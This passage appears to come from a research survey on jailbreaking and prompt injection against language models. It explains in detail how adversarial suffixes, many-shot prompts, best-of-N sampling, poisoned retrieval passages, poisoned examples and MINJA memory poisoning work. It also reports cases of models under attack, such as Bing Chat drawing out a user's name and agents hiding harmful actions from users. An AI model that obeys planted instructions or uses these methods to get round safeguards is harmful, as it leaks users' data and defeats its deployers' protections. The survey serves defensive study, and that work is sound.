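Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, reran the search with the same source models and tried the suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much the suffixes increased the share of requests each model answered harmfully, and identified harmful answers with a model trained to recognise harmful content instead of the original check for stock refusal phrases. The suffixes transferred inconsistently. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, they produced no average increase in harmful answers, even for the requests used to build them.

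All three had gone through training on preferences between answers. Models fine-tuned only on good examples were much easier to break. Suffixes built on a preference-trained model also failed to transfer, even between the two sizes of Llama-2-Chat. Suffixes built directly against the larger size raised its rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. Zou and colleagues had reported 84% success on new requests for the smaller Llama-2, so the method's results evidently vary a lot with the run and the judge.

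Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They treated both results cautiously, since OpenAI might have patched its models against published suffixes. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) measured success rates of 15.5% on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4 for suffixes tuned on Llama-2, where they had worked only 9% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign of weaknesses common to many models. The effect may be much smaller than it looks, because GPT-4 complied with 8% of the requests in the 2023 tests with no attack, and with 13.1% when simply told to begin with "Sure, here's".

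Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested images, which give an attacker far more to adjust than 20 tokens. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, they optimised images against more than 40 open models that read both pictures and text. An image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually for many different requests, but almost never worked on any other. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no model outside the group.

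In these experiments, attacks built on one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of it. When two models started out identical and one received some extra training data, an attack built on one raised a judge's score for harmful and useful answers on the other from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the attacked model itself was 87.5%. Building the attack on eight near-copies of the target, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model, brought the score close to its ceiling.

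### Transfer to newer models

*SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on suffixes built for Gemma-2, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, so that it can produce new ones without a fresh search. Its suffixes almost always worked against GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was by then a very old model. An earlier generator's success against the newer GPT-4o depended heavily on which open models its training suffixes had been built for.

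In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger transfer tests among open models. They took 100 GCG attacks from each of 20 source models and tried all 2,000 on each of five targets. On Mistral-7B, the most vulnerable target, 36% succeeded. On a second set of harmful requests, with five source models, the rate was about a third of that for Mistral-7B (11.8%) and 5.3% across all the targets.

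The evidence on stronger closed models comes mostly from attacks on AI agents, which use tools on a person's behalf. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used Qwen3-4B to build prompt injections designed to make an agent take a specific action, such as sending an email. About 25% to 36% of them also worked on other Qwen models. The rate was under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These closed models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

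Hofer and colleagues also found that GCG worked better when it forced the agent to output a plain statement that it would do what the attacker wanted than when it forced the exact command. The agent then filled in the command from the attacker's written instruction and the tool descriptions already in its context. An attacker can therefore get a precise action without forcing the exact command, provided the model follows the written instruction.

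Attackers can also develop an attack on one closed model and use it on a related one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tuned text on GPT-5-mini to be planted in an assistant's memory, then reused it on GPT-5. Success fell only from 80% to 70% when the assistant searched its memory for stored text, but from 60% to 35% when it kept the whole history in its context. Again, the attack that required more precision did not transfer. Success fell from 85% to zero on a third memory system, which needed more precisely formatted text.

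### Why a string works on a model it was not built for

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suspected that this is why attacks built on Vicuna work on GPT-3.5. Researchers had long known that attacks on a copied image classifier tend to work on the original. This explanation fits the gap in success rates between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and if it is right, attacks on Claude would work better if they were built on a copy of Claude. It fits less well with the 47.9% success rate on Claude 1.

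Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the imitation idea on open models. They trained one model, the imitator, on another model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They also included the imitator's earlier refusals in the training data so that it would keep refusing. The data contained none of the target model's responses to harmful requests. After this training, attacks built on the imitator worked better on the target in all three pairs they tried, each with models from two different families.

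They attribute this to similarity between the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes from its input. To measure similarity, they gave 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open models and checked how often two models placed the same prompts close together. The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. Accurate predictions don't imply a high success rate, though, because attacks could rank in the same order of strength on a fragile model and a robust one even if the robust one resisted nearly all of them.

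Wertheizer and colleagues found that, within a model family, attacks transferred better between more similar models, with a rank correlation of +0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs tended to have somewhat less transfer. The between-family result is usually the relevant one for attacks on closed models, because the open model an attacker builds on usually comes from a different family.

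The AnchorRep defence retrains a model to move its representations of harmful prompts away from those of another model. It cut attack transfer on Mistral from 36% to about 1%. Without the part of the training that separates the representations, transfer still fell to zero, and the model began refusing far more harmless requests. The separation therefore made the defence usable, but the experiment doesn't show that it stopped the attacks.

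Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at what a successful suffix does inside a model. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The result, *v*, is called the refusal direction, because adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes refusals less common. The push of a suffix is then

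push = a(request) · v − a(request + suffix) · v

where a( ) stands for the activations at the end of the input. A large positive push means that the suffix has moved the model away from refusing.

Ball and colleagues built 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models. Suffixes that pushed a model harder away from refusal worked on more requests, and requests that produced a weaker refusal signal without a suffix were easier to break. Similarity in meaning between two requests had little effect on whether the same suffix worked on both. On this account, a suffix transfers if it also pushes the second model away from refusal, and a suffix strong enough to break a well-defended model should work well on a weaker model. They saw this between two of the models, where suffixes built on the more resistant Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than suffixes built on Qwen worked on Llama 3.2.

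Two models may react in the same way to the same apparent gibberish partly because some of it has meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed fragments in their suffixes that read like a clumsy request to begin with "Sure", which any model that understands English might follow. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) found that one such string lay close, in a model's internal representation, to the sentences the string was built to elicit. If models read these strings as meaningful text, the ones with the clearest meaning should transfer best.

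The failure of images needs a separate explanation, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer one based on where an attack enters the model. They imagine a network whose output is

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ turns the input x into a list of H internal numbers and w reads the answer off that list. A second network holds the same information in rotated form and undoes the rotation when it reads the answer, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both networks. A change δ made directly to the internal numbers has the effect w · δ on the first network but w · Qδ on the second, where Q is the rotation. If Q is random, the strongest attack on the first network keeps, on average, a fraction of about √(2/πH) of its force on the second. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2%, and it is as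 likely to push the wrong way as the right one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture reaches a language model as something close to a direct change in its internal numbers, while all these models learned from text. To test this, they built text suffixes on pairs of models from the same collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. The suffixes transferred, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the target. Their explanation is compatible with the similarity findings of Angell and colleagues, whose measure ignores rotations, because two models can group prompts in the same way and still store them along different axes.

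The attacker's choice of target phrase also matters. *Guiding not Forcing* (2025) argues that requiring a fixed opening adds constraints that a jailbreak doesn't need and that make a suffix harder to find and less likely to transfer. Removing these constraints raised the success rate on the source model, Llama-3-8B, from 31.5% to 85.2% and also improved transfer. If this is right, specificity trades off against transfer even in ordinary jailbreaks, because each word the attacker requires is another that the next model may not produce.

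### What private weights do and don't prevent

In these experiments, keeping the weights private was enough to prevent exact control by transfer alone. It does much less to stop attackers from bypassing refusals, because they can develop jailbreaks on open models without the target's owner seeing any failed attempts. The method used by Angell and colleagues suggests that a customer could make an open model more useful for this by collecting a closed model's answers to harmless questions, which a filter for dangerous requests isn't designed to block. They demonstrated this only with open models as targets. They recommend placing separate classifiers around a model, since better refusal training doesn't prevent this kind of attack.

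Owners of closed models can also limit what their interfaces reveal, as OpenAI did with token probabilities, or retrain their models against transferred suffixes. Retraining a small model with AnchorRep takes under half an hour on one data-centre chip, but on Llama-3 it only reduced the success rate of an attack called TAP from 50% to 42%. TAP needs no gradients because it uses one language model to write readable prompts and another to score the target's replies, and revises the prompts over many rounds.

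TAP also did better than transfer against GPT-5. When Hofer and colleagues let it query GPT-5 directly, about 5% of its injections worked, compared with under 2% of those carried over from Qwen. An attacker with an ordinary account may have more success querying a recent closed model repeatedly than building strings on an open one.

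## Many-shot jailbreaking and repeated attempts

Attackers who can only query a closed model can't compute its gradients, but they can compensate by putting hundreds of examples into one prompt or sending thousands of variations of a short one. Neither approach needs a surrogate model or much skill.

### How invented dialogue changes the answer

Language models can learn a task from examples in their context, without any change to their weights. A model given a list of English words with French translations will translate the next English word even if nobody has told it to. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it usually improves with more examples.

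Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), used this ability to override safety training. They had a model without harmlessness training write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers, then shuffled the pairs and formatted them as a conversation between a user and the target model. They added the attacker's real request at the end and sent the whole conversation as a single query. After a hundred examples of the assistant complying, another compliant answer becomes a likely continuation of the text.

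The attack became practical in 2023, when the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Its basic form requires API access, because chat apps such as ChatGPT don't let users write the assistant's side of the conversation.

The table gives the percentage of harmful replies from Anthropic's Claude 2.0 in four categories of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
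|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest of these prompts was nearly 70,000 tokens, and the success rate was still rising at that length. Other tests used up to 256 examples, the most that Anil and colleagues tried. With about 8 examples, Claude 2.0 insulted people who had asked harmless questions 50% of the time, and with 256 it did so more than 90% of the time. On yes/no questions that test for psychopathic traits, all five models in the study, including GPT-4, gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time when the prompt contained more than 128 examples.

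Some of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0. The next-best black-box attack in the comparison succeeded on 2%.

### Reading the power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

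The left side is the average loss on a harmful reply, the same kind of quantity that GCG minimises. C sets the loss at the start of the curve, α sets how fast the loss falls as examples accumulate, and K is the value it never falls below. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic axes.

Suppose that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0 (invented values, chosen for easy arithmetic). With one example, the loss is 8, which means a typical probability of e^(−8), or 0.03%. With 16 examples, the loss is 2 and the probability is 14%. With 256 examples, the loss is 0.5 and the probability is 61%. The attack looks useless over the first few examples even though the loss is already falling steadily, so a developer who tests only short prompts could miss the attack.

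A defender should care more about α than about C, as the same numbers show. If safety training doubles C to 16, the attacker needs 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 61%, which may not fit in a short context but does fit in a long one. If training instead halves α to 0.25, the attacker needs 65,536 examples.

In-context learning on six tasks unrelated to safety, including trivia and logic questions, also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking uses the same mechanisms as ordinary learning from examples, in which case it would be hard to remove the jailbreak without damaging that learning. They also offer a toy model in which one component of the network averages information over all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average converges, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional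 to 1/n. They didn't test whether real models work this way.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples because their loss fell faster. This pattern may not be general. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, a formula in which model size changed only the floor, not the exponent, fitted the data well on two of the ordinary tasks.

### What safety training changes

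Both supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning raised the starting loss on Claude models but left the slope roughly the same. Anil and colleagues then trained models on many-shot attacks paired with harmless replies, and this too changed only the starting loss. An attacker can undo some of that gain by combining methods. For example, adding a phrase of agreement to the start of every answer made the attack more successful at every prompt length.

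In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 conversations, some of them many-shot attacks that ended in a refusal. This flattened the slope on all four of their test sets, in some cases to zero or slightly past it, and nearly eliminated jailbreaks at 48 examples. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

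The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, so their models had to generalise to longer attacks. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 65 examples and tested on no more than 48. On one test set the slope became flatter but did not reach zero, and they projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They thought an attack that long would not fit in the model's context, which they took to be 8,192 tokens, but Meta released Llama 3.1 with a context of about 128,000.

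They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company hosting the model removes the markers that separate user from assistant, so the attacker has to invent substitutes. On the model without extra training, this alone stopped the jailbreaks on three of the four test sets. On Claude 2.0, however, when Anil and colleagues swapped, translated or replaced the speaker labels, the slope hardly changed and the attack seemed to work slightly better. In one analysis they used "banana" and "orange" as the labels, and within a few exchanges the model's internal representations of those words came to resemble its representations of "user" and "assistant". The model can apparently learn a substitute format from the prompt, as well as the behaviour the attacker wants.

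The simplest defence that Anil and colleagues tested was also the most effective. They placed a warning before and after the incoming prompt, telling the model that the question might be a trick and that it could refuse. Against attacks with 205 examples, this cut the success rate from 61% to 2%, while putting 20 examples of refusals before the prompt only cut it to 54%. They didn't measure how often the warning makes the model refuse harmless requests, or test attacks designed to get around it.

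### How specific the control is

Many-shot prompts give an attacker good control over the manner of a reply. The examples can lead the assistant to comply, be rude, answer yes or no, or adopt a particular personality. On yes/no questions, this control lets the attacker choose the exact answer, which is one bit.

Attackers have much less control over longer replies. Anil and colleagues measured the loss on particular harmful answers, and for the four categories in the table it stayed in the hundreds. A loss of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷⁴, so even when a third or more of the replies were harmful, the chance of getting one specified answer word for word was negligible. An attacker can use tens of thousands of tokens to control whether the model complies, but not the exact wording of its reply. Token forcing gives much finer control with far less text, but it usually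 requires gradients.

The examples don't need to match the request, which helps an attacker who has no samples of the information they want. Prompts containing only discrimination examples failed to produce deceptive content, but a mixture of examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In most other categories, leaving out examples of the target topic weakened the attack but didn't stop it.

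For some models, the content of the examples hardly seems to matter. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) found that repeating a single question and answer hundreds of times could jailbreak Llama models, even when the repeated pair was harmless. A model can't learn to comply with harmful requests from a harmless exchange, so length or repetition must weaken refusals in some other way.

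### Misalignment from a handful of examples

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless financial advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In October 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in the context can produce the same effect without any training. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context increased the misalignment.

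In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way examples are presented affects the model's later replies. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of bad financial or extreme-sports advice, either as its own earlier answers or as excerpts from documents, then asked it 64 broad questions, mostly on other topics. Presenting the advice as the model's own answers raised the rate of misaligned replies by 30 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. When the same advice was presented as documents, less than 1% of replies were misaligned. In one case, after seeing reckless advice presented as its own, the model told a lonely person who had moved abroad to cut off their existing social support.

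An explicit instruction to continue in the same style removed the document format's protection. In a separate test with the financial advice, the instruction raised misaligned replies from 0% to 68%. It had no such effect when attached to sound advice, so misaligned replies required both the bad behaviour and a cue to continue it. A system prompt that labelled the block as untrusted evidence cut the rate from 40–56% to zero in 105 replies per condition, though Liu and colleagues didn't test attacks optimised against that defence.

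This is a strong effect for eight examples, but it gives the attacker little precision. An attacker who supplies bad investment tips gets a generally reckless assistant but doesn't choose what it will say about loneliness. The effect could matter more if the examples came from third-party text in another user's session.

Bad financial examples affected Gemini most when there were two to eight of them. The effect faded in longer contexts as the model refused more often, the reverse of Claude 2.0's behaviour in 2024. Grok 4.1 was also susceptible, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. Smaller open Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused or became incoherent, even with 128 examples.

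That is encouraging, and a plausible reason is that developers have had time to train against many-shot attacks, which Anil and colleagues disclosed to them. But Liu and colleagues measured whether bad behaviour spreads to innocent questions. A model could pass that test and still answer a dangerous request after several hundred examples of compliance, particularly in a context much longer than any in these experiments.

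### Asking ten thousand times

Attackers can also send the same request many times, with small random changes, until the model produces a harmful reply. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts each, randomly scrambling letters, changing capitals and adding typing noise each time. The method got harmful replies to 89% of the requests from GPT-4o, 78% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% from Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered request had worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

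Most successes came well before the 10,000th attempt. With 100 attempts per request, the attack had a 50% success rate on GPT-4o, for $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sending a request 500 times without the random changes was far less successful. Similar attacks worked on images of text and on recorded speech.

When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time. This unreliability is a much bigger drawback for an attacker who relies on planted text than for one who can keep asking.

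Repeated attempts also multiply judging errors. If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand as a success, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes for a request the model never answered. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the flagged replies by hand for this reason.

Many-shot jailbreaking works well with repeated attempts. Adding many-shot examples to each attempt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the number of attempts needed for a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. The paper reports this as a 28-fold improvement, though these figures give about 22-fold.

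### Why success grows slowly across many requests

Hughes and colleagues fitted their results with another power law:

−log(ASR) = a·N^(−b)

ASR is the attack success rate after N attempts, and a and b are fitted constants. On text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) lists Llama 3 8B as an exception to this fit.

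A power law is surprising here, because the chance that a single request survives N independent attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explain it by the differences between requests. Easy requests fall quickly, and the ones left over are increasingly hard. They assume that each request has its own fixed success probability, that attempts are independent, and that the probabilities across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests still unbroken is then

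failure(N) ≈ C·N^(−ν)

where C is a constant and ν depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. (Feng and colleagues write ν as α.) When nearly all requests have fallen, this is almost the same as the formula from Hughes and colleagues, with ν in place of b.

Suppose 100 attempts leave 40% of requests unbroken and ν is 0.4. After 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share is 0.40 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or about 16%. If every request were equally hard, the share would be 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. Feng and colleagues used this method to predict success at 1,000 attempts from data on 100, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler baseline.

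The number of attempts changed the ranking of attacks here too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator on the first try but better by the fifteenth.

### Can added text make the growth exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan argue in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Kempner Institute, Harvard, June 2026) that adding an adversarial string to the request can change the form of the scaling law. They call this prompt injection, but the string goes into the attacker's own prompt, so it is a jailbreak in the usual sense.

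Let P be the probability that one reply to a given request is safe. Across all requests, the chance that k attempts fail is the average of P^k. Halder and colleagues assume that P has a highest possible value, e^(−μ), and that the share of requests within a small relative distance ε of that value is about c·ε^ν. For large k it follows that

failure(k) ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only contributes a constant. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law. If the added string gives even the hardest request some minimum chance of a harmful reply, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum chance of 2% per attempt, that factor is 0.98^k, which is about 13% after 100 attempts and less than two in a billion after 1,000.

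In their experiments, strings built with GCG produced this faster growth on Llama-3.2-3B. The stronger model they tested, listed as GPT-Turbo-4.5, still followed the power law under attack. They attribute this to the string being too weak, relative to that model's safety training, to raise the floor for every request.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both laws. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent never settled. On one small Qwen model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. Biroli also found exponential growth with no adversarial string, and attributes it to the limited number of test requests. Once the attack has succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve follows (1 − p)^N for that request. The curves for smaller random subsets of the requests became exponential sooner, as expected if this explanation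 is correct.

The criticism is convincing for plain repeated sampling, but it doesn't establish what an adversarial string does. Biroli's model leaves out optimised attacks such as GCG. The tests used open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most tests added noise to the models' internal representations of the text instead of changing letters. A human check on one model also found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge, although the exponent drifted under both. A string that makes the hardest request easier to break would also make the curve for a finite test set turn exponential sooner, so either explanation could account for Halder and colleagues' curves.

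The dispute matters most to a developer who wants to use a small test to estimate how many dangerous requests the model will still refuse after a large attack. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, only a single value of p matters. Under all of these models, the chance that every attempt fails then falls exponentially with the number of attempts, provided p isn't zero and the developer lets the attacker keep trying.

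## Text planted where someone else's AI will read it

An attacker may hide instructions in an email or on a web page to make another person's assistant take one particular action, such as sending the attacker a confidential file. Assistants are supposed to send files, so refusal training doesn't teach the model to refuse. The action is harmful only because the wrong person asked for it, and the model has to infer who asked from the text alone.

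Precise control can be surprisingly easy with planted text. Specifying a ten-token address from scratch would take about 156 bits, but the attacker writes the address into the text, so the model only has to copy it. That leaves about one bit of uncertainty, over whether the model acts on the text or just reads it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt.

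### From planted text to action

The attack goes through several stages, and it can fail at each one.

The attacker first has to put the text somewhere the assistant might read it, such as a public page, a code repository or the victim's inbox. Email is the easiest of these to direct at a particular person, since the attacker can choose the recipient.

The assistant then has to retrieve the text. It usually searches a mailbox or database for a few passages that seem relevant to the user's request and adds only those to its context, so the attacker has to guess what the user will ask about.

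Once the text is in the context, the model has to follow it instead of summarising or ignoring it. The assistant then needs a suitable tool and enough permission to carry out the action, and the user may have to approve it. If the goal is to steal data, the attacker also needs a way to get it out of the company's systems.

The overall chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(completed, if followed)

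With invented values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, one email to one employee has a 3% chance of success. If the attacker sends the same email to 100 employees and their sessions are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. Assuming independence favors the attacker, because a filter that catches one copy of the email will probably catch every copy.

Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on a mock assistant and two real products, Microsoft's Bing Chat and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. They built the mock assistant on OpenAI models and gave it tools for search, email and memory. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. In most cases, it kept following the planted instructions for the rest of the conversation.

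In one test, the planted text instructed Bing Chat to find out the user's real name. A researcher playing the user asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. It later offered a link that would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted text included instructions to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but didn't suggest any of these questions. The attacker had precise control over the goal but almost none over the wording. This helped the attacker, because the model could adapt its approach to the victim.

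The mock assistant also forwarded a malicious email to everyone in the user's address book, which would let the attack spread like a computer worm. In another test, it fetched new instructions from a server the attacker controlled. GitHub Copilot was harder to control. Instructions hidden in a software package could affect its suggestions, but they were much less effective in larger programs, where they competed with more code for space in the context.

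These demonstrations used prepared content. They showed which kinds of attack were possible in 2023, but not how often any of them would work.

### Poisoned retrieval databases

Many companies connect a model to a database of documents so it can look up answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *PoisonedRAG* (Wei Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) measured how many false documents an attacker must add to such a database to change the answer to a chosen question.

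Each planted passage has two parts, S and I, placed one after the other. For a target question Q and a false answer R, the passage has to meet two conditions:

retrieval: S ⊕ I is among the k passages most similar to Q

generation: the model answers R when it reads I alongside Q

An attacker who can't see inside the search system can use the question itself as S, because few passages are more similar to a question than a copy of it. The attacker then has a language model write I, a short paragraph that supports the false answer, and checks that a model gives that answer when shown the paragraph.

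The researchers planted five passages per question in databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the false answer for 91% to 99% of the target questions, depending on the database.

A large database offers little protection, because the model receives only the five passages the search returns, and the attacker may have written all five. Retrieving more passages helps, since genuine ones then appear beside the false ones. The attacker must know roughly how people will phrase the question and be able to add documents. Adding documents is easy on a public wiki and much harder in a company's own files.

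This gives the attacker fine control over the content of a short answer, but only for the chosen questions. It affects everyone who asks the poisoned database one of those questions, and it lasts until someone removes the passages. The passages don't need to contain instructions. They present false claims as reference material, so a model that ignored every planted instruction could still repeat them.

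### Poisoned examples

Developers often put worked examples in a prompt to show the model how to do a task, and an attacker who can influence those examples can plant a hidden rule. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) did this with text classification in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*. For example, an attacker could add the same innocuous sentence to several negative film reviews in a prompt, leaving their correct labels unchanged. The model learns to associate the sentence with the negative label, and then labels a glowing review negative if it contains that sentence. Across three test datasets, the method worked 95% of the time on average on Meta's OPT models.

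A person checking the examples would find no wrong labels. But the attacker controls only which of two or four labels the model gives, which is one or two bits, and only when the trigger sentence is present. The attack reaches every user of the poisoned prompt for as long as the examples stay in it. Inserting the examples is the hard part for an outsider, unless the application draws them from customers' submissions or past conversations.

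Planted text can also steer a model in a general direction. Greshake and colleagues gave Bing Chat a short biography of a conservative or liberal person and told it to agree with that person, without naming any political topic. Its answers then leaned toward that person's politics on a range of topics throughout the conversation. Bad examples without such an instruction may have less effect when they arrive in a document, as Liu and colleagues found with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

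### Poisoned memory

An assistant with long-term memory can carry an attack into later sessions. Greshake and colleagues showed this with a simple store of notes, where the planted text made the assistant save part of the attack. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the notes from the last conversation, which put it back under the attacker's control.

That attack needed planted text, whereas Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed MINJA, short for memory injection attack, for an attacker who is just another user of the same agent. It targets agents that save each request with the reasoning behind the answer and later retrieve similar records as examples to follow. The attacker can't edit these records, but can influence what the agent writes in them.

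In a test with medical records, the attacker's goal was to make the agent look up the wrong patient. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a remark that leads the agent to conclude that A's data is now stored under patient B's number. The agent answers and saves the exchange. The attacker then sends similar requests, shortening the remark each time, until the saved records contain the false reasoning but none of the remark that caused it. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves those records, copies their reasoning and returns B's data.

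More than 95% of attempts to plant such records succeeded, and in most tests the records then misled the agent on more than 70% of victims' requests. The method depends on users sharing one memory, which many products don't allow. It also requires the agent to retrieve the false records ahead of genuine ones, which should be harder in a memory full of ordinary requests about the same patient.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that the security company Varonis found in Microsoft Copilot. The chain combined malicious links with persistent memory poisoning to leak sensitive data. Microsoft has since patched it.

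The table compares these forms of attack with a single planted email.

| Planted text | What the attacker can fix | Whose sessions it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One email with instructions | An action and its destination | The recipient's | While the assistant can still retrieve the email |
| False passages in a database | A short answer to a chosen question | Everyone who asks that question | Until someone deletes the passages |
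| Altered examples in a prompt | One label out of a few, when a trigger appears | Everyone who uses the prompt | Until someone replaces the examples |
| False records in shared memory | A swap of one name or item for another | Users who ask about that name or item | Until someone clears the records |

### How often agents give in

The largest test of attacks on AI agents took place in spring 2025. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They offered prizes for getting the agents to break their rules, for example by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (about one in 30) succeeded. Andy Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) described the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

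The low success rate per attempt counts every failed attempt, including those by beginners. When the organisers collected the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 tries. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

Human-written attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. The computer-built injections of Hofer and colleagues, by contrast, almost never carried over from a small open model to GPT-5. Human-written attacks probably transfer better because they are readable messages, such as a fake policy update or a note that appears to come from an administrator, and exploit habits that most assistants share.

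The 2025 contest mixed planted text with attacks typed directly into the chat, so its totals don't measure prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports results from a later contest that tested only prompt injection. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid it from the user. Of 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, but the rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about a 17-fold difference.

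How often these attacks succeed depends on the setting as well as the model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety test report published with the model in February 2026, reported no successful injections in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic has since released several newer models.

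If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, 200 attempts would almost always produce at least one success. The lower figure suggests that every attempt failed in some scenarios, while a few attempts were enough in others. The same unevenness makes the success rate of repeated jailbreak attempts rise more slowly. A company therefore can't learn much from an average rate about whether its own use of an agent is one of the safe ones.

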